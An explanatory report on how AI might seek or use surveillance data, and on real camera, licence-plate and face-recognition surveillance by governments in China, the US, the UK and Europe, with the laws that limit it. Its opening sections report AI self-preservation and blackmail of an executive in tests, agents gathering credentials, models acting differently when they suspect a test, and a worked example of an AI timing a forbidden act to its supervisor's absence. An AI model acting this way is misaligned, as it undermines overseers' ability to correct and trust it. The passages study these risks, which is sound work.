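Some researchers expect a sufficiently capable AI to gather information even when no assigned task requires it. The argument goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). They argue that whatever an AI's final goal is, some intermediate aims will help achieve it, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and improving its own thinking. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Knowing more usually leads to better decisions, so a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, would have a reason to seek information about the people who could stop it.

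Decision theory gives a way to calculate how useful a camera would be to an AI. Suppose an AI wants to take a forbidden step that works only when its supervisor is away from the desk, which is half the time. Success is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth −100, and doing nothing is worth 0. If it acts without knowing where the supervisor is, it gets 0 on average. If it can see the desk through an office camera, it acts only when the supervisor is away and gets 50 on average. The camera is therefore worth 50 to it.

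That assumes the AI can look without risk. If tapping the camera carries a probability *p* of discovery, and discovery would end the plan and bring a loss of 100, the average becomes 50(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is positive only if *p* is less than one third. The numbers are invented, but they show that an AI that expected good monitoring would have a reason not to spy, even if the information were useful.

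Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador objected to this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), saying that animals want to survive and dominate because they evolved, whereas AI did not evolve. But part of the argument doesn't depend on instincts. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

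The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow presents a more serious challenge in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were random. He found that they lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open later, but found no such tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list. Watching people can help an agent leave less to chance, so his result gives some support to the worry that an AI would gather information without being told to. But he thinks such tendencies support Bostrom's larger conclusions only weakly.

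The most important objection for cameras is that an AI seeking information would not necessarily seek video of people. Bostrom himself noted that not all knowledge is useful for every goal. An AI that wanted to avoid being shut down would probably learn more from its developers' email than from every street camera in their city. Collecting footage would also be worthwhile only if the AI's goal lasted long enough, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Short runs are not complete protection, because agents in the OpenAI and AISI incidents left notes that other agents found and used.

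The Hugging Face incident includes the closest real example of what Omohundro described. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and login details because these might be useful to the group. This is good evidence that agents can come to seek such things because they are useful for many purposes. But the group's activity had grown out of the assigned test, and the agents mainly sought information about computers. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents.

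### What tests of behaviour can show

In a 2025 experiment, models did use personal information against someone. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues let models read the email of a fictional company, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had designed the story to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and the model had permission to read the emails. The result is therefore evidence that a model may misuse a secret it comes across, but not that it would go looking for one.

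In another version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in a test. Recent models often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use.

The suspicion can also distort results in the other direction. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and tried newer models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. On the real internet, they might have behaved better or might have mistaken it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

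Asking a model about its behaviour is not a reliable check. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at various points in the run whether its actions might do real harm, it admitted the possibility 13 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the time when the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that the model could behave this badly.

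Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour because it shows that a model can act that way under at least some conditions. A clean result may only mean that the model recognised the test or that the testers did not think of the right situation. A useful test for cameras would give agents an ordinary errand and leave an unprotected video stream accessible, with the answer to the errand visible on the stream in only some trials. Developers could also search their records of real use for agents that opened camera streams nobody had mentioned, since an agent running a real errand has less reason to suspect a test.

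## Where AI already reads camera and phone data, and how people respond

Police forces and intelligence services in several countries already use AI to search camera and phone data. Most have lawful access to it, so they don't need to break in. People can usually see the cameras, but not the software that analyses the pictures or the officers who search the results. Some people avoid lawful activities once they learn that a government may be watching. Surveillance that nobody suspects can't discourage anyone in this way, but it can still help the police find and arrest people.

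### New software behind China's old cameras

China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, according to *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security by Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney. The police installed many of their cameras in the mid-2010s. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times investigation, uses procurement documents and interviews to show how local governments are modernising these networks. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* links the work to a 2024 order from the public security minister, issued after a series of violent attacks.

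Older systems could find a person in recorded video only if the operator supplied a picture. With the latest Hikvision products, an officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching clips. Other new software sends alerts about erratic driving, a growing crowd or someone lingering on a bridge.

The town of Yaodu in Sichuan budgeted 900,000 yuan ($132,000) for 175 cameras with software of this kind, or about $760 per camera. At that price, replacing all 600 million cameras would cost about 3.1 trillion yuan, ten times what analysts think the authorities spent on the first generation. Many of the cameras don't belong to the police, so the actual cost would be lower, but still far beyond most local budgets. Some police forces therefore keep their old cameras and replace only the servers between the cameras and the data centre, a change that passers-by have no way of noticing.

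The procurement documents show what officials want to buy, not how well it works. Industry executives told the Financial Times that the new tools had saved police in Hangzhou a lot of time, but their companies sell the tools. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), a review of some 76,000 earlier procurement notices and related documents, found that the systems were at best partly coordinated and that their effectiveness was uncertain. RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a 2026 study of Chinese police journals and planning documents, describes similar problems. The police ministry has built systems that profile the whole population, but other agencies have much narrower tools. Trying to intervene before anything happens produces more false alarms, and local officials have reasons to manipulate the data.

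A false alarm can be dangerous even when a person could have checked the picture. ICWA's *From keeping records to keeping watch* describes how police with drawn guns ordered Taki Allen, a Black teenager, to the ground outside his Baltimore high school in October 2025. Surveillance software had reported a gun, but he had been eating Doritos.

Hong Kong upgraded its existing cameras more openly. *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*, in The Straits Times, reports that the police switched on face recognition across a network of roughly 5,000 cameras on 16 November 2026 and plan to have 60,000 by 2028. According to Zhao (2026), *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the police promise to keep personal data for no more than six months and to have officers review whatever the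 system flags. Residents who missed the announcement would not have known that the cameras had gained face recognition.

### The Xinjiang police platform

The best-documented Chinese system is an older one from Xinjiang, where the government has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines an app that officials there used to communicate with a central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it to see what it prompted officers to collect and investigate.

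The platform combined the locations of people's phones, identity cards and vehicles with records of electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Machines at some checkpoints also collected identifying information from the phones of people passing through. The system flagged anyone who used a phone registered to somebody else, used more electricity than "normal" or left their registered area without permission. Officers could report people for often avoiding using their front door, and the app listed 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp. A flag led to an investigation, and some people flagged ended up in "political education" camps.

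The app didn't require officers to tell people why they were collecting this information. Residents could see the checkpoints and had to answer officials' questions about their exercise equipment and relatives abroad, but they couldn't tell which answer or meter reading had made them a suspect.

Human Rights Watch had no password for the app, so it could not see the data in the system or measure how often the flags were wrong. Many of the flags would not have needed advanced AI, since a simple program can compare an electricity bill with the average. The harm came from combining the records and from a policy of detaining people on very weak grounds. Better software would let a government search for more kinds of behaviour, but the government would still decide whether to treat something like avoiding the front door as a crime.

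### Intelligence services search for behaviour

Intelligence services can now search video by describing what somebody did. *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a June Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, draws on interviews with nearly a dozen people, including current and former intelligence officers in four countries. An officer can ask for two men handing over a bag, a recently repainted car, or a car that has passed the same spot several times in a short period. After finding a person of interest, the officer can quickly build a record of what that person did and whom they met over several months.

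Israel used AI tools on camera footage from Tehran. These tools can also make an old camera hack more useful. Iran hacked cameras in Israel too, but got limited use from them because it couldn't process the continuous stream of images.

Most claims about performance come from people who use or sell the tools. A co-founder of Airis, a Washington company, said that AI had cut some searches from days to minutes. Officers can also reportedly search for a person who has changed clothes several times in a day. That is surprising, because published programs for following people across cameras do much worse after a change of clothes. The newer tools may be better, or officers may tolerate many wrong suggestions to get a few useful ones.

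Israel's search for the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar shows the limits of identifying people from camera footage. Israel and its allies tried to identify him in crowds by his walk, but soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter. A drone filmed him shortly before he died but did not identify him because he was wearing goggles and had a scarf around his head.

Some governments use these tools on their own streets. The Tel Aviv company Conntour counts Singapore's home affairs ministry among its clients, and an official from an unnamed European country told the Financial Times that the country uses the technology in its cities. People there may not know that officials can use the cameras to search for what they do.

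After the killing of Khamenei, Russia's security services responded to the risk by switching off parts of the surveillance system that protects Vladimir Putin and his closest aides. They kept those parts off until engineers had tried to isolate the system from the internet.

### Licence-plate cameras in the United States

The largest American police camera network consists of automatic licence-plate readers, which together can show where a car has been over days or weeks. Flock Safety, the leading supplier, told The Washington Post in August 2026 that it had over 120,000 cameras in 6,000 communities. Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) compared that figure with two outside counts, about 110,000 from volunteer mappers and as many as 175,000 from a private researcher.

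Flock doesn't publish the cameras' locations, but it offers police departments a public web page to describe how they use the system. In September 2026, 1,517 departments and other agencies had one. Together they listed 39,465 cameras, or 36 percent of those on the volunteers' map. In Florida the figure was only 6 percent. Finding out who runs a camera is much harder than seeing one on a pole, and the map names an owner or operator for only 12 percent of them.

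Police departments that own cameras often let other departments search the records. Inkstick's *Inside the Fight Against the Growing US Surveillance State* reports that federal and out-of-state agencies accessed data from Capitola, a small seaside town in California, more than three million times between 2024 and early 2025. Most of these were probably nationwide searches that included Capitola automatically, since few of the cars they were looking for can have been near the town.

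IBTimes UK's *Police Could Use Nationwide License Plate Cameras to Track Women Travelling* describes how a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras, some in states where abortion was legal, while investigating a woman who had taken abortion medication. The office and Flock said officers were worried about her safety. Police records later raised doubts about this explanation, though nobody charged her over the medication.

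Even a police department that owns the cameras may not know who is using them. In October 2026 Flock acknowledged that agencies outside California had been able to search some Californian networks by mistake during 2025. Its logs were too limited to explain every case.

The digital rights group EFF obtained records of more than 12 million Flock searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches related to protests. Police in Tempe, Arizona, apparently looked for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period. In a few cases, officers were investigating threats against the protesters.

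These searches make up fewer than one in 10,000 of the total, so officers don't mainly use the network to monitor protests. But EFF could count only searches in which the officer had mentioned a protest. In about a fifth of all searches, or 2.4 million, officers gave only a vague reason such as "investigation", which someone following a former partner could also have typed.

Local cameras also help with immigration enforcement, sometimes against the local department's own rules. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported in May 2025 that local police were running Flock searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports migrants. A year later, EFF found a less visible method. ICE maintains a list of licence plates called "Immigration Violator", and a police department can select it in Flock's software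 to get an alert when a listed car passes one of its cameras. Flock says ICE doesn't receive the alert, but an officer can pass it on. Police in Sparks, Nevada, had selected the list although their public page listed immigration enforcement as prohibited. Only 13 agencies had answered EFF's records requests by then, too few to estimate how common this is.

PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a secretive Border Patrol programme in which an algorithm flags cars based on where they came from, where they went and which route they took. Officers have stopped, searched and in some cases arrested the drivers. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) adds that the agency hid some of its plate-reading cameras in ordinary traffic equipment and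 also used plate data from local police and private companies.

### Doorbells and immigration agents

Doorbell cameras belong to households, so the police usually have to ask the owners or the company for footage. Amazon's Ring planned to let police departments send such requests through Flock's software, but dropped the plan in February 2026 after a Super Bowl advertisement showed neighbours' cameras searching for a lost dog. Many viewers wondered what else the cameras could search for. *Flock stories*, by Cushing, Masnick and Maass, attributes Ring's decision to that backlash.

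Ring's dog search compares a missing pet's photograph with video from nearby cameras and shares a match only if the camera's owner agrees. Another Ring feature, Familiar Faces, recognises regular visitors after the owner names them. A visitor may never learn that the camera has identified them. Neither feature is evidence that Ring secretly searches for people on behalf of the police.

Immigration officers at ICE use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and compare their faces with government records. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes a plan to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, committed about $805 million to surveillance contracts between January and late July 2026, more than in any full year from 2021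 to 2025, according to Biometric Update's *DHS surveillance spending tops $2.9B as domestic enforcement architecture expands*. These totals include drones and the processing of visa applicants' fingerprints, so they overstate spending on cameras and phones in the street.

Biometric Update's *Court records detail Clearview AI's role in ICE protest surveillance* shows how agents combine these sources. Investigators in Minnesota noted the licence plates of people attending a meeting at a church, then added photographs and personal details from social media and other records. They also used Clearview AI, a search engine for faces. One search about a protester returned pictures of a different man and of his wife and child. The records became public only because a defendant's lawyers filed them in court.

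Some observers of immigration operations in Minnesota said that agents addressed them by name, although they had never introduced themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026) documents cases in which agents drove to observers' homes. These accounts show that agents identified people, but not which tool they used. A licence plate would have been enough to identify them. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) uses court records from Maine to show how ICE's data on a person can also reach border officers.

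### Live face recognition in Britain

British police announce most of their live face recognition in advance, put up signs near the cameras, and publish unusually detailed results. The table combines figures from several forces, including figures from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and from six consecutive entries in Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026).

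| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | Not given here | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon, south London, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | Not given here | Not given here | 173 |
| Greater Manchester, 12 December 2025 to 9 January 2026 | 116,308 | 55 | None confirmed | 14 |
| Sussex, about three months | 180,000 | 61 | None | Not given here |
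| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The police in Croydon made one arrest for every 2,700 faces they scanned, compared with one in about 8,300 in Manchester and none at the railway stations. These differences don't necessarily reflect the quality of the software, because results also depend on who the police are looking for and where they set up their cameras. Biometric Update reported that the railway trial cost more than £320,000.

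Alerts often don't lead to arrests. Of the 52 alerts that Manchester officers confirmed as correct, 14 led to arrests, 25 to some other outcome and 13 to no action. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, argues that most people London's system flags are not serious wanted criminals. The police reply that some are offenders whose release conditions they need to check.

London police are using live facial recognition more. The Croydon cameras were on lampposts, and officers monitored them remotely instead of from a van. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the police plan similar cameras in the West End and Soho. Each force normally compiles its own watch list for each deployment and discards it afterward. LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital* reports that the national police lead for face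 recognition wants forces to share a watch list of the most serious offenders.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* quotes the head of the force: "This is not secret surveillance." That is a fair description of live scanning in London, because a person who sees the sign knows what the camera does and can sometimes take another route. At railway stations, the police immediately delete the face data of anyone who isn't on the watchlist.

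But they keep the ordinary video from those stations for 31 days, and an officer can take a still from it and search for the face among the custody photographs. People in the picture see no sign of the search. Britain's data protection regulator audited the London police and found more serious problems with these later searches than with live scanning, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. All three of the regulator's urgent recommendations concerned the later searches, and it couldn't confirm that investigators followed the rules on how long to keep the pictures. It still rated the controls on both methods as reasonable overall.

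### Do people change their behaviour?

The best-known study of chilling effects, *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (Penney, 2016), counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. In June 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden to reveal that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting data from large internet companies. Views of the articles fell by 20 to 30 percent after the revelations, depending on the comparison, and the trend changed from rising to falling.

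This design shows when readers' behaviour changed, but not why. The Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier had increased interest in terrorism, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The lasting change in trend is harder to explain by the bombing. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches in 11 countries. After the revelations, people searched less for terms that raters had judged likely to get them into trouble with the US government. Both sources of data suggest a real effect, though neither can show what individuals were thinking.

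Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of the news. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would comment on or share it. Some had first seen a reminder that the government might be monitoring them. The reminder made people who thought such surveillance was justified less willing to express an unpopular opinion. It didn't silence everyone, and the participants only imagined what they would do.

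There is less evidence about cameras. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38 percent of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from an event if the police were using live face recognition there, though people don't always do what they say in surveys. *Big brother* (2024), by Kiley Seymour and colleagues, tested an involuntary response. Among 54 participants, those who knew that cameras were filming them became aware of faces in a visual test almost a second faster than the others. This suggests that being watched can make people more alert, but it doesn't show that they avoid any activities as a result.

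*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the strongest study of face recognition and protest. It compared police purchases of face recognition in China with news reports of local unrest. Police bought more of it after unrest, so a simple comparison would misleadingly link the software to more protests. The study therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but not police budgets. Good weather led to fewer protests in places where police had already bought more face recognition than in places where they had bought less.

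The result is good evidence that the purchases helped suppress protest, but it doesn't show how. People may have stayed at home because they knew about the cameras, or the police may have found the organisers before anyone gathered. News reports may also miss small protests, especially where the authorities control the press.

Surveillance has not obviously kept American protesters at home. The demonstrations of October 2025 were, by some estimates, among the largest in the country's history, even though licence-plate cameras recorded many of the cars people drove there. But most of the protesters probably didn't know how the police could search those records, and nobody can count the people who did know and stayed away because of it.

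Publicity has led other people to try to get rid of the cameras. Police1's *Why cities are rethinking ALPRs* reports that American cities have cancelled contracts and that Florida's transport department ordered local agencies to remove plate readers from state roads. Some opponents have cut cameras down, painted over them or set them on fire, and a few cities have covered their own with rubbish bags. People can resist in these ways only if they know where the cameras are and what they do.

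### Surveillance that nobody suspects

Secret surveillance can't chill people who have no idea it might exist. The NSA's programme began in 2007, but Penney found the drop in 2013, after newspapers had described the programme. His data don't go back far enough to compare readers before and after it began.

Merely suspecting surveillance can change how people behave, even if nobody is watching. In *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting* (2006), Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts put a picture above the honesty box in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in weeks when the picture showed a pair of eyes as when it showed flowers. Later reviews of many such experiments found no reliable increase in generosity, so the 2006 study probably overstated the effect. Fear of the police may well affect behavior more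 than a photograph of eyes does.

East Germans all knew that the Stasi, their secret police, relied on hidden informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compared neighbouring areas on either side of regional boundaries, where the number of informers differed for administrative reasons. It found that years after the system collapsed, people in the more heavily watched areas still trusted each other and their institutions less, and also earned less. Some of this may reflect what people learned when the Stasi's files were opened, but residents had long suspected that a neighbour or colleague might be informing on them.

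A government that wants to frighten people has a reason to make surveillance visible. Schneier and Penney describe a Chinese man with unpaid loans whose face, name and identity number appeared on a large electronic billboard when a camera recognised him at a Beijing junction. Secrecy is more useful to a government that wants to identify its opponents before they can change their habits.

Xu Xu studied that second use in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), which followed Chinese counties as they introduced digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists increased, and spending on public services fell. Xu argues that better information lets officials single out their opponents instead of trying to win over everyone. This kind of surveillance can weaken a protest movement without frightening the general public, because most people never learn why the organisers disappeared.

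AI may increase suspicion even where nobody uses it. People who know that software can search footage from any camera can't easily tell whether a particular camera is connected to it. The published studies don't measure how much this changes behaviour.

### Crime, wanted people and missing people

Cameras reduce some kinds of crime. Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues combined 40 years of research in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019). Crime fell by about 13 percent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. Cameras had the largest effect in car parks and no clear effect on violent crime. They worked better when someone was actively watching the pictures. Software that watches constantly might provide the same benefit more cheaply, but most of these studies predate it.

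Studies of whether AI tools reduce crime have had mixed results. Cynthia Lum and colleagues ran a randomised trial of licence-plate readers in two areas of Virginia and reported in 2011 that patrols using them had no measurable effect on crime. The police had only a few readers, though, compared with thousands in today's networks. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities and found in 2024 that serious violence, including murder, fell after police adopted face recognition. The cities chose when to adopt it, so other changes in policing could explain part of the fall.

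Police forces point to the people they have caught. Dallas officers credit plate readers with helping solve 14 murders in 2026. In London, live face recognition has contributed to more than 3,000 arrests since 2024, and over 2,000 of those arrested have appeared in court, according to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*. By an earlier count, about a quarter of the arrests concerned violence against women and girls. Some of these people had probably avoided the police for a long time, and finding them without cameras would have taken officers many hours.

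None of these totals shows how many suspects the police would have found anyway. Britain's police inspectorate has suggested that forces don't collect the data needed to judge how well face recognition works in investigations. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports a larger claim, but a city's murder rate depends on too many things to credit one technology with a drop. Hong Kong's police link their camera network to more than 2,800 arrests. They made those arrests before they switched on face recognition across the network, so the figure is evidence only for the cameras.

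The London results show that police can catch wanted people without hiding what the cameras do. Some suspects presumably see the signs and turn back, but hundreds don't. Secrecy would matter more when investigating spies or organised gangs, who would look for cameras and change their plans.

Searching for missing people is perhaps the least controversial use. A false match usually leads only to a phone call or a short visit, and the family wants the search. On the first day of a trial of handheld face recognition, London officers used it to identify an intoxicated woman who had been walking into traffic and couldn't say who she was. Hong Kong's police expect their system to help find children lost in crowds.

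In April 2018, police in Delhi used software to compare photographs of about 45,000 children living in care homes with records of missing children, and reported 2,930 matches in four days. Later that year they told the city's High Court that the software was only about 2 percent accurate, so the number of matches is a poor guide to how many children got home.

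## What laws and institutions have prevented so far

Laws have limited secret surveillance most when someone discovered it and could challenge it in court. They have done much less about foreign spies, insecure cameras that people already own, and data that a government can buy. Some of the strictest rules are too new to have much of a track record. For example, the EU's security requirements for new cameras don't fully apply until December 2027.

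### Computer crime law

Breaking into a camera or phone is a crime in most countries. The main American law against it, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and a camera counts as a computer. Telesforo Aviles, a technician for the alarm company ADT, added his own email address to customers' accounts when he installed their cameras. He logged in to about 200 accounts more than 9,600 times over four and a half years, and in 2021 a court sentenced him to 52 months in prison.

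The Act is weaker against people who have permission to open the data. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction under the Act in 2021 because his job gave him access to the database, even though he used it for an improper purpose. An officer who looks up a former romantic partner's car may break other laws or be fired, but probably doesn't violate the Act.

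Watching a camera that has no password may not be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In a 2022 case about a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, a federal appeals court reasoned that the Act's ban on unauthorised access probably doesn't cover pages open to everyone. Courts haven't firmly settled whether the same reasoning applies to a bedroom camera that its owner left open by mistake.

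Companies can also sue under the Act. WhatsApp sued NSO Group over an attack on about 1,400 devices, and in 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge cut that to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. The case took six years to produce that order, which protects only one app. NSO's government customers were not defendants, and its Pegasus spyware is still infecting phones.

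Foreign intelligence officers are unlikely to be punished under these laws as long as they stay at home. American prosecutors have charged GRU officers with hacking in several cases, but Russia doesn't extradite them. The South Korean camera hackers were within reach of their own country's police, but the police caught them only after they had sold hundreds of videos.

### Security rules for new devices

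Since 29 April 2024, Britain has barred makers, importers and shops from supplying connected consumer products with passwords that are easy to guess or the same on every unit. The maker must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long it will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by stating a very short one. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

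A ban like this would keep something like Mirai out of new cameras. It would not have helped owners of the DJI Romo, whose weakness was on the maker's servers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further because it also covers servers that a product needs in order to work. The Act became law in December 2024 and applies in stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning.
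- From 11 December 2027, makers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws. They must also provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people would normally stop using the product sooner.

Security cameras and baby monitors are among the products that face stricter checks before sale. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover.

In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security experts warned that the 24-hour rule would give government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which agencies could use for spying or hackers could steal. The final law still requires the report but lets authorities delay passing it on in some cases.

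Neither law makes anyone replace or repair the cameras already in people's homes. The EU law's reporting rule covers older products, but the law's main requirements apply to a product sold before December 2027 only if the maker substantially changes it. A camera bought in November 2027 could still be running in 2036 without ever having had to meet those requirements. Iranian hackers were trying to exploit a nine-year-old flaw in 2026, so a weakness could realistically remain a target for that long.

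The United States has no national equivalent, but since 2020 California has required connected devices to have a unique password or make the user set one. The FTC acts against companies after something has gone wrong. In 2023 Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million after the FTC alleged that employees and contractors had been free to watch customers' private videos. One employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women before a colleague noticed.

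### Europe's limits on lawful surveillance

European data protection law, the GDPR, requires anyone who records identifiable people to have a lawful reason and, normally, to tell them. It exempts purely household activity, but the EU's top court ruled in 2014 that a home camera covering a public street doesn't qualify for the exemption. Few neighbours complain about doorbell cameras, so the law matters more for businesses. In 2021 Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for using live face recognition in its shops.

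The GDPR has been much less effective against companies outside Europe. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI €20 million for collecting photos of people's faces from the internet, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law. Police then need approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

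The ban does not cover searches of recorded video. The Act classes these as high-risk, which means more paperwork and, in many cases, separate approval. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for defence or national security, so an intelligence service could run face recognition on a street camera where the ban stops the police from doing so.

Hungary tested these limits in March 2025, when its parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants by face recognition. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act, since attending a march is not a serious crime. Whether it did depended partly on whether the police system, which compares still pictures, counts as live. Very large crowds still marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not penalise participants. Public defiance seems to have protected the marchers at least as much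 as the Act did.

### American warrants for phone location

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution normally requires the police to get a warrant before they carry out a search. For decades, courts held that it didn't protect information people had voluntarily given to a company, an idea called the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception, holding that the police need a warrant to get seven days or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether they need one for shorter periods, and it said it was not questioning the use of ordinary security cameras.

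The Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery at a credit union in Virginia had no suspect. Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* explains that they got a geofence warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of the building during about an hour. Google first supplied locations without names, the police narrowed the list, and Google then identified the remaining accounts, including Okello Chatrie's.

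The majority held that getting cellphone location data is a search even when the data covers a short time, and even when Google holds it instead of a phone company. But the police in this case did have a warrant (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*). The justices left the lower courts to decide whether it was specific enough. Chatrie's lawyers say it was not, because Google had to search the data of millions of people to comply.

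The ruling may not help Chatrie even if he wins that argument, because the first judge to hear the case found the warrant invalid but let prosecutors use the evidence, ruling that the police had acted in good faith. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito accused the majority of posing as a champion of privacy without affecting the outcome. Macdonald (2026) also notes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that the decision does not ban the police from getting location histories.

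A design change at Google may protect more people than the ruling does. In December 2023 the company announced that it would store location histories on users' phones by default instead of on its own servers. That would leave Google with no central record to search, though other companies still have such records.

Courts have disagreed about long-term police surveillance by camera. In the summer of 2021, one federal appeals court held that police needed no warrant to record the outside of a man's house for about 18 months with cameras on public property. Another ruled, by eight votes to seven, against Baltimore, whose police had hired planes to photograph most of the city during daylight. The pictures showed people only as dots, but officers could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house, which the majority found too much like tracking everyone's phone. Software that follows people across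 thousands of street cameras would resemble the planes more than the cameras outside one house, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on such software.

### Data the government can buy

American agencies have long held that they don't need a warrant for data that anyone can buy, including the phone locations that brokers collect from apps. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as covering purchases. It said its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search Americans' locations. *Chatrie* involved a warrant, so it did not settle whether agencies need one to buy the same information.

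Internal rules have not always prevented misuse. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought phone location data. One employee had used the data to track coworkers.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a court order for many government purchases of personal data from brokers, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict these purchases. The FTC has banned some brokers from selling location data that reveals visits to places such as clinics and churches. Its order against Gravy Analytics makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it limits sales to the government less than sales to other customers.

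### A foreign intelligence law that has expired

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies compel American companies to help them collect the messages and calls of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each person. In principle that could include video a foreigner keeps with an American cloud service. The agencies aren't allowed to target Americans, but they collect Americans' side of any conversation with a target. The FBI can then search the collected data for an American's name or phone number without asking a judge.

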